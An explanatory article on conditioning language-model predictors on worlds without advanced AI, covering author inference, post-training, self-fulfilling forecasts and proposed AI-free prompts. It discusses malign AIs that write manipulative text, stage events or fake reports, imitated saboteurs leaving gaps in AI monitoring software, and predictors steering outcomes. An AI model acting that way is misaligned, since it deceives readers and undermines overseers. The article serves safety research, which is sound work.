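# Conditioning language-model predictors on worlds before or without advanced AI

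## What does it mean to treat a language model as a predictor and condition it?

Conditioning a language model on an AI-free world is a proposed way to use very capable AI systems safely. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. If its developers trained it only to continue documents, it can serve as a predictor, meaning a model that estimates which text would come next in the world that produced its training data. Under the proposal, people would ask the predictor only about AI-free worlds, which are past or counterfactual worlds where no powerful AI exists to write or influence the text. The aim is for the model to imitate human authors and never a dangerous AI. Researchers worked out most of the theory in 2022 and 2023, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested prompts that set a past date and models trained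 only on old text.

Developers first create a base model through pre-training. They collect an enormous body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model assign probabilities to each token based on the tokens before it. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss is −log p, and training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. No forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities.

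A predictor must learn more than grammar to achieve low loss. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Continuing it well requires multiplication, while continuing a forum thread requires some model of the people in it, including their aims and ways of writing.

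For most products, developers add a second stage, post-training, in which they fine-tune the base model to speak as one character, the AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: training on curated sample conversations, reinforcement learning on human preferences, and training to follow a written specification of how the assistant should behave. Many newer models also go through long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones.

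### The world behind the text

A base model continues whatever someone types as if it were the opening of a document, because pre-training doesn't distinguish a user's request from any other text. The prompt is therefore evidence about what kind of document it belongs to. If it starts with a dateline and a byline, the document is probably a news story, so news-like continuations become more probable. Conditioning a predictor means restricting its predictions to worlds that fit some evidence, usually by putting that evidence in the prompt.

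*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) describes what a very good predictor would have to represent. It treats the world as a network of hidden states, such as what a laboratory is working on or who won an election. The model receives only text, which reaches it through a data-collection process the paper calls the "camera". For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events into training text: people write about the events, some of the writing reaches the internet, and software scrapes the pages, filters them and cuts them into tokens. A good predictor has to model the camera as well as the world, though it is uncertain which version of the camera a given model learns. No prompt can elicit something that could never have passed through the camera.

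A language model treated as a predictor first infers which hidden states could have produced the prompt, then predicts what text would follow from them. Conditioning on a later event can therefore change the probability of earlier ones. For example, if a document reports that someone dug up treasure in Toronto today, the treasure was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. The document's date is another hidden state the model has to estimate.

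What the model infers from a prompt also depends on its training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he moved to be near family. But Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, and a model trained on data that included this fact would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake. The prompt could then make the model predict the aftermath of an earthquake, when the user meant only to change where one person lives.

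Hubinger and colleagues consider it implausible that a capable model would imitate one author at a time without modeling the world, since what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent the writer's immediate environment in some detail and distant matters more coarsely. The network of hidden states is a conceptual aid and does not describe the model's circuitry.

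The same view of language models implies a limit on what a prompt can do. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and co-authors, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen displaying a diamond in front of the lens, and the camera would still show a diamond. Conditioning on the camera's image therefore leaves open whether the diamond is in the vault or has been stolen.

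Prompts have this weakness too, because a user can fix a fact only to the extent that observations imply it. Suppose a user wants a world in which AI development has stopped, and opens the prompt with a newspaper report that a war has destroyed the chip factories. Real destruction would explain the report, but so would a thriller, a hoax or a careless newspaper. Hubinger and colleagues call a condition like this an observation conditional, because it states what someone saw or wrote rather than what is true of the world. A web address above the report would help, but the address is also text that somebody could have faked or mislabelled.

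### Bayes' rule in odds form

How strongly an observation implies a fact is a question for Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. For two hypotheses A and B about where a text came from:

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(text | A) / P(text | B)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which is how much more likely A was than B before anyone read the text. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely this text is if A is true than if B is true. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds.

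Suppose a newspaper prints an unsigned column. Ben writes one column in ten and Anna writes the rest, so the prior odds on Ben are 1 to 9. The column contains the word "whilst", which appears in 60% of Ben's columns and 2% of Anna's. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30, the posterior odds are 30 to 9, and the probability that Ben is the author rises from 10% to about 77%. A predictor then has to use these probabilities to predict the text that follows. Suppose Ben ends half of his columns with a joke and Anna a tenth of hers, regardless of the earlier words. The chance of a closing joke was 14% before "whilst" and is 41% after it, which is the average of the two authors' rates weighted by how likely each is to be the author. If Ben had written only one column in a thousand, the same word would have raised the probability that he was the author to only about 3%.

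Some evidence suggests that language models do something like this. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles in 22 roles, including a librarian and a pirate, and then asked it whether it had written a given summary. In its default assistant role, the model gave "me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summary and 0.05 for the pirate's. When it answered in one of the more distinctive roles, its answers tracked how much less uncertain it was about the text in that role than in the assistant role, a measure close to an average likelihood ratio. The evidence is correlational, and G. did not identify a mechanism.

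### Does the picture fit models that speak as an assistant?

The argument so far is about base models, but the systems most people use in 2026 have been trained much further. One view is that this further training changes less than it seems to. A prompt alone can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 experiment in which the prompt began with fourteen sample conversations and the model continued in the same helpful style. Fine-tuning might do the same thing more firmly, with each training example serving as evidence about what sort of character is speaking. The fine-tuned model would still be a predictor, but its condition would be stored in the parameters instead of the prompt.

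Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, supplied the mathematics for a common kind of fine-tuning. A reward r(x) scores each text x, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the base model. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, base model)

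and the distribution that does this best is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability for the text, β sets the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule again, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If one text gets 2β more reward than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e², about 7.4. If the base model gives a text zero probability, it stays at zero. Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the top-scoring text and no longer resembles prediction.

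The proof covers the ideal end point, which real training only approximates. A reward also isn't an observation from any world, so there may be no plausible author whose writing would score highly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as a patchwork of many speakers' traits, with values that depend on what the fragments happened to contain.

Some experiments fit the idea that post-training mostly selects from what is already there. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of the internal features were specific to the fine-tuned model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models on stories about human characters, the assistant could pick up the characters' traits, as if it were one more character in the collection. Fine-tuned models also often go back to continuing documents outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues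 gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it produced the file metadata of a programming notebook in which such a line might appear.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning is a harder case. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained this way. The training raised first-attempt success on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated text with the base model, substituting the trained model's word only where the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain, and just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Much of the ability seems to have been present in the base model already. But sharpening the base model's own distribution, which makes its likelier texts even more likely,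 brought no consistent gain on these problems, and each substituted word could change everything generated after it. Zhang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about the largest ones.

In their 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues call the selection view "plausible, but uncertain" for reinforcement learning from human feedback and describe two ways it could fail. Training might begin with a predictor imitating a helpful agent and then remove everything except the agent, because the reward no longer requires predicting anyone else. Or the condition might take too much capacity to store. A prompt takes up no parameters, but a fine-tuned model has to store its condition in them, and an agent with a simple goal of its own, which works out during use what will earn reward, could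 be more compact. This is a serious difference for the proposal, because changing a predictor's condition changes whose text it produces, while an agent may pursue its own goal under any condition. They suggest mixing pre-training data into fine-tuning, or using the KL penalty, to preserve the model's general ability to predict.

At least one result is hard to explain as pure prediction. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message stopped just before the outcome, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants the base model stayed near 50%, as a predictor of coin flips should. So the assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues conclude that equating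 fine-tuning with conditioning is "somewhat too strong", though they still expect the character of the assistant to explain most of what such a model does.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, go further and suggest that post-training moves a model from simulating a character towards being one. They measured entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, and found it three to four times lower when fine-tuned models continued their own text than when they read other text. Base models showed no such gap between their own writing and other models'. In the open model OLMo-3, the effect appeared with fine-tuning on sample conversations and grew in the later stages, including reinforcement learning. G. and Lindsey also raise a more modest explanation, that training makes the model more confident about assistant text. Unsurprising text lowers entropy even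 in base models. The models they tested were also well behind the 2026 frontier.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much reinforcement learning a model can undergo before it should no longer be treated as a predictor. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, holds that models trained only on prediction have remained predictors through substantial scaling, and that small amounts of reinforcement learning merely draw out a character the base model already contained. Hubinger thought current models were still largely in that position, but expects enough training on long real-world tasks to create coherent agents. Bostock (2026), in *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, is more sceptical, arguing that long reasoning depends on machinery for generating several answers, comparing them and picking one, little of which involves imitating anyone. *Shaping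 the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning now uses at least as much computation as pre-training, so the assistant may drift far from any character in the pre-training text. Marks and colleagues agree that scaling up post-training could have this effect, but had not noticed their account of assistants making worse predictions during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

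Even a mild departure from prediction is a nuisance for someone who wants what a human author would write in a world without AI. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that post-training removes a base model's natural flexibility to take on whatever personality the context calls for. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined the internals of a small fine-tuned model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and found that a core of assistant features stayed active while it played other roles. A chat model that writes as a physicist of 1930 may well be writing as an assistant playing that role, so a base model is the more natural choice.

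## Why keep advanced AI out of the predicted world?

A predictor imitates the author it infers from the prompt, including that author's limits. Getting outstanding work therefore requires a prompt that implies an outstanding author. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), it wrote a short essay explaining that there is no single solution. When they labelled the same title a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote something framed as a solution. This way of prompting becomes a problem as AIs become the best available authors for more and more tasks.

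### The better the text, the likelier an AI wrote it

The argument from authorship has four premises:

1. A predictor infers who probably wrote a document and continues it as that author would.
2. As AI systems improve, an AI becomes the likeliest author of exceptionally good text.
3. A powerful AI might be malign, in which case it would shape its text to manipulate whoever reads it.
4. An imitation of such text could do harm even if the predictor is much less capable than the AI it imitates.

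If all four hold, a model with no harmful aims of its own could produce harmful text when asked for exceptionally good text.

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to illustrate how the quality of a work affects whether a human or a machine probably produced it. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a machine. Quantity matters too, because as AIs publish more, any given article is more likely to be theirs, even before a reader considers its quality.

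AI also began solving famous problems in mathematics in 2026. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A predictor trained on text from 2020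 would attribute a proof of a great conjecture to mathematicians, but one trained on news from 2026 would have good evidence for attributing the next such proof to an AI, particularly if the proof is very long.

The Riemann proof also shows that a human and an AI can share authorship. Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Nor does a capable AI have to be malign. A chess engine, for example, can play a brilliant game without trying to manipulate anybody. Evidence that an AI wrote a text is therefore much weaker evidence that a malign AI wrote it, and how much weaker depends on the predictor's estimate of the share of capable AIs that are malign.

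Hubinger and colleagues also had a small piece of direct evidence. They gave text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, the heading "The future of AI", and it produced a bland essay about job losses and other effects on society. The model completed the words "This article was written by" with "an AI writer" when they came after the essay, and with "Sophia" when they came directly under the heading. Perhaps the model had detected signs that its essay was machine-written. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a credit so late in an article might be typical of AI authors. They caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI, and they got different outputs when they repeated the test later. Better evidence than this anecdote now exists.

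### Do models infer authors this way?

Knowing who is speaking should help a model predict text, since people's values and habits persist across documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* hypothesizes that pre-training teaches models to infer who is speaking. Chess is a clean test of this because the text contains only moves and every player has a rating.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models only to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million human chess games. Karvonen then trained a simple classifier on the larger model's internal activations to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% for the same method on an untrained network.

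The model also used its estimate of skill when choosing moves. When games began with 20 random moves, it beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish only 16.7% of the time. Karvonen raised the win rate to 43.2% by adding a "high skill" direction to the model's activations. Random moves look like poor play, so the model may have been playing poorly to match. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) found a similar benefit with much simpler statistical models, one for each skill level. Estimating a player's level from the game so far and using the model for that level predicted moves better than taking the most confident answer from all the models.

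The largest models can also identify who wrote a piece of ordinary prose, a much broader domain than chess. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed models a single document and asked who had written it. Across 36,427 documents, three leading models distinguished human from AI prose with 94–95% accuracy, and one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, mistook only one of 9,687 human texts in English for AI writing. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer who wrote 55% of about 15,000 unpublished reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference.

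Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before 2022, a weakness that bears directly on asking about the past. When it made this argument about texts in which an AI had put human ideas into words, its accuracy on who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. However, dates rarely determined the verdict. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four verdicts on either the prose or the ideas for each of three leading models, no more than rerunning the same prompt did.

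These models had extensive post-training and were answering a direct question, whereas the argument is about what a predictor does when it continues a document. The evidence on base models is less favourable. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions, on German texts. Classifiers reading the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers were often near chance, and some models ranked the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. Earlier work that G. cites also found that some post-trained models recognise their own writing while base models do not.

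Laubrock also tested whether the models used prior odds. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others stated 80%. By Bayes' rule, that difference should multiply the odds of AI authorship by 16 for every text, a shift of 2.77 in log odds. The base models shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted too far, shifting by up to 3.9 times the correct amount. If large base models behaved like these small ones, they would raise their estimates of AI authorship too little as AI authors became more common.

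I expect that gap to close, or at least it would be unwise to rely on it. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a model's general capability and its accuracy at this task. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified the source of both the prose and the ideas for 27% of documents, compared with 91% for the best models of 2026. No experiment has yet shown whether a large base model's continuation changes once the text begins to look machine-written.

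### Would an imperfect imitation be dangerous?

A predictor can predict a malign AI's writing without having been trained on any. It only needs to assign some probability to such an AI existing, either in the world its training data came from or later, and to model what the AI might try to do, which human authors already understand. That probability rises if a prompt calls for something humans are very unlikely to produce. For example, a model prompted for a complete solution to AI alignment dated one year ahead might predict text written by a deceptive AI to manipulate the people asking. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict malign superintelligences before any exist.

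Ordinary human writing about dangerous AI might make a model trained on it more likely to adopt bad goals. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* points to evidence that this happens when a powerful model is trained on predictions that such models will have bad goals. This claim is about the model's own character rather than whose text it predicts, and the evidence is still thin. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

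Hubinger and colleagues compare a predictor of limited ability to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. The researcher is no cleverer than before, but trusting the result would be very unwise, and they think hundreds of such researchers could threaten humanity's survival. Suppose a company asks for software to monitor its AI systems. A competent programmer playing a saboteur could, without superhuman skill, leave a gap that a reviewer would miss.

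One objection is that imitating a more capable system doesn't make a predictor more capable. In games from the normal starting position, for example, the "high skill" direction raised the win rate of Karvonen's chess model only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training data was already better than the model, which left it little room to improve. By the same reasoning, a weak predictor imitating a superintelligence would produce weak manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading a prediction of a malign superintelligence's output is always fatal. That assumption is sensibly cautious for planning, but it overstates the danger from a weak model. The harm should depend on how capable the predictor is and how much its readers rely on work they can't check.

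People can accept the Riemann proof without trusting Claude's motives, because the proof checkers don't depend on them. But there is no equivalent of Lean for checking a research plan for safe AI. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs and thought it unlikely to work in general, because people can't formally specify most of what they want from a powerful AI, and the checking system may have flaws of its own.

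They conclude that predicting the future without excluding AI authors does nothing to lower the overall risk, because the method is safe only if we were already going to be safe. Suppose people use a predictor to read the next decade's safety research early. If that decade's AIs will be trustworthy, the research is probably safe to read, but the world was already on course for safety. If the AIs will be malign, they may have written the predicted research, and the method fails just when people need it.

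The conclusion is slightly overstated. Early access to good research could still save time in a world that was heading for safety, and in a dangerous world, humans might still do the research for the first few years. But asking only about those years already means choosing the predicted world because it lacks malign AIs, which is what the proposal recommends.

### Predictions that make themselves true

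The second argument would apply even if every AI in the predicted world were benign. People will act on a powerful predictor's answers, and a model that represents the world well may also represent those reactions. It could then select an answer partly for its effects, such as a self-fulfilling prediction, which helps bring about what it predicts.

Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a model trained on past stock prices and news. Developers ask it for the price of a share in a year's time, and investors trade on the answer. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that a forecast of $100 causes no reaction, and the price ends between $80 and $120. A forecast of $70 triggers a sell-off and a forecast of $130 triggers a rush to buy, and in both cases the price ends within $5 of the forecast. Within each of the three ranges, every whole-dollar price is equally likely.

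After the $100 forecast there are 41 possible prices, so the lowest expected loss is log 41, about 3.7. After either extreme forecast there are 11, and the lowest expected loss falls to about 2.4. A model that chose the forecast with the lowest expected loss would predict either a crash or a boom, since the two are tied. Investors as a group would much prefer the boom, but each investor who believes in the crash still does better by selling, so disliking the forecast doesn't stop it from coming true.

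The same incentive is more worrying when the question is about something more important than a share price. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, which discusses AI systems that only answer questions, warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if no forecast exactly fulfils itself. Hubinger and colleagues note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones, so a more predictable world need not be a good one. People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if its forecast looked terrible, but that only favours futures that look good to whoever reads the forecast.

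It is uncertain whether a language model would behave like this. The text used in pre-training already exists, so the model's predictions can't change it, and training neither rewards nor punishes the model for considering its influence. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a 2022 post, describes two ways a model might handle a question about the effects of its own answer. It might rely on how it would ordinarily expect people to react to such answers, as GPT-3 seemed to do in preliminary tests. Or it might look for an answer that stays true after people hear it, which the post describes as more dangerous because the result could be far from anything that would normally happen.

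Critics have doubted that training would produce manipulation at all. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter argued that if a model made worse predictions now to get easier ones later, training would correct those errors. That is a good objection to long-term scheming, but it doesn't apply to the share forecast, where the self-fulfilling answer is also the most accurate one available. A commenter on *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* doubted more broadly that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, would lead to such behaviour. This is reassuring for a model that has only predicted existing text, but less so for one whose developers later reward it for forecasts that people have acted on.

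Checking a forecaster's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because one with a perfect record might have foreseen events or helped to cause them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect them.

### Why well-meaning AIs have to go too

Some remedies leave AIs in the predicted world and change the predictor or the question. Developers could score the model only on outcomes that its answers cannot affect, such as text that people have already written. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* notes that this rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that the model might do badly on futures in which people use it. *The Case for Predictive Models* proposes asking for a separate prediction for each response people might make,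 so that the response is part of the question. In *The Scientist AI*, the research organisation LawZero wants to build a predictor with no preference about how events unfold. Such a predictor would have no reason to steer the share price, but it could still reproduce a malign author's text if asked to continue the wrong document.

Hubinger and colleagues see two difficulties with the simpler idea of asking about a world where nobody reads the model's answer. First, it would be strange for people to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer a sinister explanation. Second, that world may contain other predictors. Suppose a bank uses an honest one to predict the first model's answer about the share, then trades on the result. The first model's answer now affects the price even though no human has read it. If the bank's predictor also accounts for how others will respond, each model's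 best answer depends on the other's.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should contain no powerful AIs at all, because self-fulfilling predictions can arise through any AI capable of anticipating the model, whatever its intentions. If the only concern were who wrote the text, the bank's predictor would be acceptable and excluding malign AIs would be enough, since text from a well-meaning AI is presumably safe to read. Excluding all powerful AIs also rules out benevolent ones that could have written superhuman work, which leaves the predictor with whatever people could plausibly have written.

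## Which AI-free worlds have been proposed?

Most of the proposals come from a small group of researchers working with Evan Hubinger in 2022 and early 2023. Their running example was AI alignment research, because it is hard, valuable and something people might manage given enough time. For this purpose, an AI-free world must be one where powerful AI is unlikely but people can still do the research and write it down.

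| World | What the prompt would contain | What keeps AI out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Research | A ban on machine-learning research in 2000 and a textbook from the year 4000 | Law, with tight controls on chips and software | The model must predict 2,000 years of invented history |
| Near future | Safety research dated up to five years ahead | Too little time to build a powerful AI | Short stretches of research, and less protection as AI advances |
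| Export ban | News that the US has stopped exports of chip designs | A delay while companies build new factories | A gain of only a few years |
| Cultural turn | Evidence of a society that values only human work | People no longer want AI | The change itself can look like an AI's doing |
| Disaster | Reports of ruined chip factories, a war or an AI winter | A shortage of chips, money or industry | The disaster may disrupt the research too |
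| Probably aligned AI | Reports that all major developers use a safer method | Nothing, but any AI is likelier to be benign | Users must already know of a safer method |
| Gap before the present | Documents dated after the training data ends | The world had less advanced AI then | Less training data and a short period to ask about |
| Rewritten past | Reports that contradict the historical record | The invented event | The model may treat the reports as fiction or fakery |
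| Unread answer | Evidence that a random draw told people to ignore the predictor | Nothing, because the draw removes only the answer's influence | Other AIs remain in the world |

### A ban that lasts two thousand years

In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) first considered a prompt that introduces a superhuman author, Alice, as the world's best alignment researcher and lists open problems she has solved. Alice might well be a deceptive AI, so Jermyn tried describing worlds where an AI could profit by seizing power openly, in the hope that a deceptive one would give itself away. But an AI that acted only in ways too subtle to notice would pass any such test. Jermyn also considered having humans do the work slowly.

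The prompt for this second design, Patient Research, describes a long history in which humanity agrees in 2000 to ban research on making machine learning more capable. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, a limit that would cover the processor in the first IBM PC of 1981, which had 29,000. Software that performs optimisation gets the same scrutiny as aircraft software, and computers can run only programs that have passed inspection. Humanity spends 2% of GDP on alignment.

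These arrangements last for 2,000 years. Some people break the ban, but nobody builds a system with human-level ability in any domain on a fixed list. In the year 4000, researchers announce that they have solved alignment and publish a textbook with proofs. Over the next century, engineers build proof checkers under close supervision and use them to verify the book, and independent researchers read it and agree it is correct. The prompt ends by introducing the textbook's contents, and the model's continuation is the book.

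The ban and the chip limit make an AI author unlikely, and the money and time make humans more likely to succeed. The century of checking is meant to exclude a textbook whose writers were confident but wrong.

As written, the prompt asserts all this, although a user can supply only observations. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) describes a more practical form, in which users write press statements, news articles and research papers like those the chosen world would produce, then end the prompt with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". For Patient Research, some of those documents would have to come from a civilisation 2,000 years ahead, and nobody knows what its newspapers would look like. Patient Research also specifies many details, whereas Lucassen and Hubinger advise using the broadest condition that works, because every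 extra detail makes the world less probable.

Jermyn acknowledged that the design depends on a predictor that stays accurate under any condition and over very long periods. Two thousand years might also be too short, in which case the most likely worlds that fit the prompt could be ones where somebody did build a powerful AI, or where the researchers were confused. Jermyn proposed asking for several textbooks from slightly different histories, comparing them, and checking the proofs with software built in the real world. Comparing the textbooks should expose confused authors, but it is less likely to expose a malign AI, which would have a strong reason to keep its textbooks consistent.

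Readers raised two stronger objections. One thought the prompt was more likely to be explained by a deceptive AI staging an odd history than by humans turning against computers on their own. Jermyn asked why, and they didn't settle the question. Another reader doubted that a model would work through the history, given the computation required, and saw no added safety if the story only set the textbook's tone. Jermyn replied that the model need only predict what people would observe and write, using a good approximation of human thought and a rough one of physics. That makes the amount of computation more plausible, but the textbook was supposed to be good because people had spent 2,000 years on it, and there is no obvious way for a model that skips those years to reproduce their discoveries.

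### Staying close to the present

In July 2022 Jermyn considered which conditions would remain usable if a model could handle futures that follow from its training data but not pasts that contradict it. If a prompt describes a world where the Industrial Revolution never happened, aeroplanes might still appear in that world's later history because the training data contains so much about them. The model's predictions would then come from a narrow and very peculiar set of worlds. To avoid this, every condition has to concern events after the training data ends.

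The simplest prompt of this kind needs no invented events. Users ask the model what the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, will contain in five years, or sooner if five years seems too risky. They can add that researchers concentrated on a particular problem. They can also ask for a post titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago" and use its advice to choose the next prompt.

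Running many of these predictions in parallel would help much more if alignment divides into parts that people can solve separately than if each discovery depends on the one before. Jermyn warns of a problem with telling the model that five years of predicted research already exists today and asking for five years more, because research appearing overnight almost guarantees that a powerful AI was involved.

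The only protection in these prompts is that nobody has had time to build a dangerous AI, and that protection has weakened. In 2022 it was reasonable to hope that humans would write most of the next five years' research. A predictor trained on text from 2026, which includes reports of AI proofs of famous conjectures, is much less likely to predict this for the following five years.

To gain time, Jermyn proposes conditioning the model on a report that the United States has banned the export of designs for machine-learning chips. Most of these chips are designed in the US and made abroad, so a ban would delay production by a few years while companies built American factories. The report would be fairly plausible because the US has often adopted protectionist policies and could justify the ban on national security grounds. But the ban would not affect chips that companies already owned.

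To get thousands of years of research, Jermyn suggests that users first delay powerful AI, then steer civilisation away from wanting it, and finally let the researchers work. The change in culture might come from a religion whose followers find dignity only in the fruits of human labour and put their efforts into something like exploring space.

The order matters because a sweeping change in human values could itself be the work of a malign AI. Suppose, for illustration, that such a religion has a 1% chance of spreading naturally, while a malign AI would be certain to stage its spread. If there is a 10% chance that a malign AI exists by then, the AI explanation for the religion's success is about 11 times as likely as the human one. If a chip shortage has already cut that chance to 0.1%, the human explanation is about 10 times as likely as the AI one. The relevant order is that of events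 in the predicted world. The order of reports in the prompt doesn't matter, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way. A chip shortage that begins after the religion has spread can't rule out an AI that was already behind it.

Even then, Jermyn would proceed cautiously, perhaps one month of predicted history at a time, looking for a likely and entirely human path away from AI. A commenter thought somebody would build a dangerous AI before any model could predict a thousand years of alternative history. Jermyn wasn't confident either way, but hoped the resources needed for the prediction would grow more slowly than the length of the history.

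### Disasters that stop AI development

Hubinger and colleagues extend the idea of a chip shortage to almost any event that would slow AI down. Their list includes a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, an international dispute that breaks supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing, a catastrophic solar flare, and an AI winter (a long slump in funding and interest). A prompt might begin with news coverage of an earthquake in Taiwan, which produces the majority of the most advanced chips, and continue with the title of a research paper from several years later.

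The event must slow AI substantially without being too improbable under the predictor's estimate, which may differ from the user's. A model with an excellent grasp of international politics might assign a major war an extremely low probability, even if its users think one could easily happen. The users would then have conditioned on a much less likely event than they intended.

The most extreme version is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue for a long time. The survivors might never be able to use what they discovered, but they only have to write it down for people in the real world to use. Lucassen and Hubinger observe that a plan can therefore be excellent to predict even if it would be terrible to follow. Conversely, a plan that would be good to follow can be less useful to predict, because the prediction provides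 only text. If the predicted world signs a good treaty on AI, nobody in the real world is bound by it, although a detailed account of how the negotiators succeeded might be useful.

A disaster that stops AI thoroughly will probably also disrupt universities, computers and everything else that research depends on. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a government could ask for weapon designs from a world where global war had prevented powerful AI, and that terrorists could ask about a world where a pandemic had prevented it and then build the virus. No report about the future can reduce the probability of a malign AI below the model's estimate of the probability that one already exists and could fake the report.

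Hubinger and colleagues suggested trying weaker versions of these conditions on existing models. Researchers could check whether mentioning an earthquake in Taiwan damages a model's other abilities. They could also compare increasingly implausible prompts, from a fall in the production of GPUs (the chips that run most AI), to all AIs spontaneously melting, to a claim that it is currently ancient Greece. Few people seem to have pursued the wider programme. *The Case for Predictive Models* reports that reactions to the 2023 paper were mostly positive but its ideas "largely failed to gain traction".

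### If an AI gets in anyway

A user who has described a chip shortage can't be sure that the model has ruled out every AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that the prompt should also make it likely that any AI in the predicted world is aligned. For example, it could include reports that all the major laboratories have adopted whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The reports could instead describe the adoption of imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model.

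One objection to using this as the main defence is that people who know a safe way to build a powerful AI could build it instead of asking a predictor what would happen if they did. One answer is that a predicted world can have advantages that the real one lacks, such as better coordination between laboratories, more openness, and more thorough stress-testing of systems before release.

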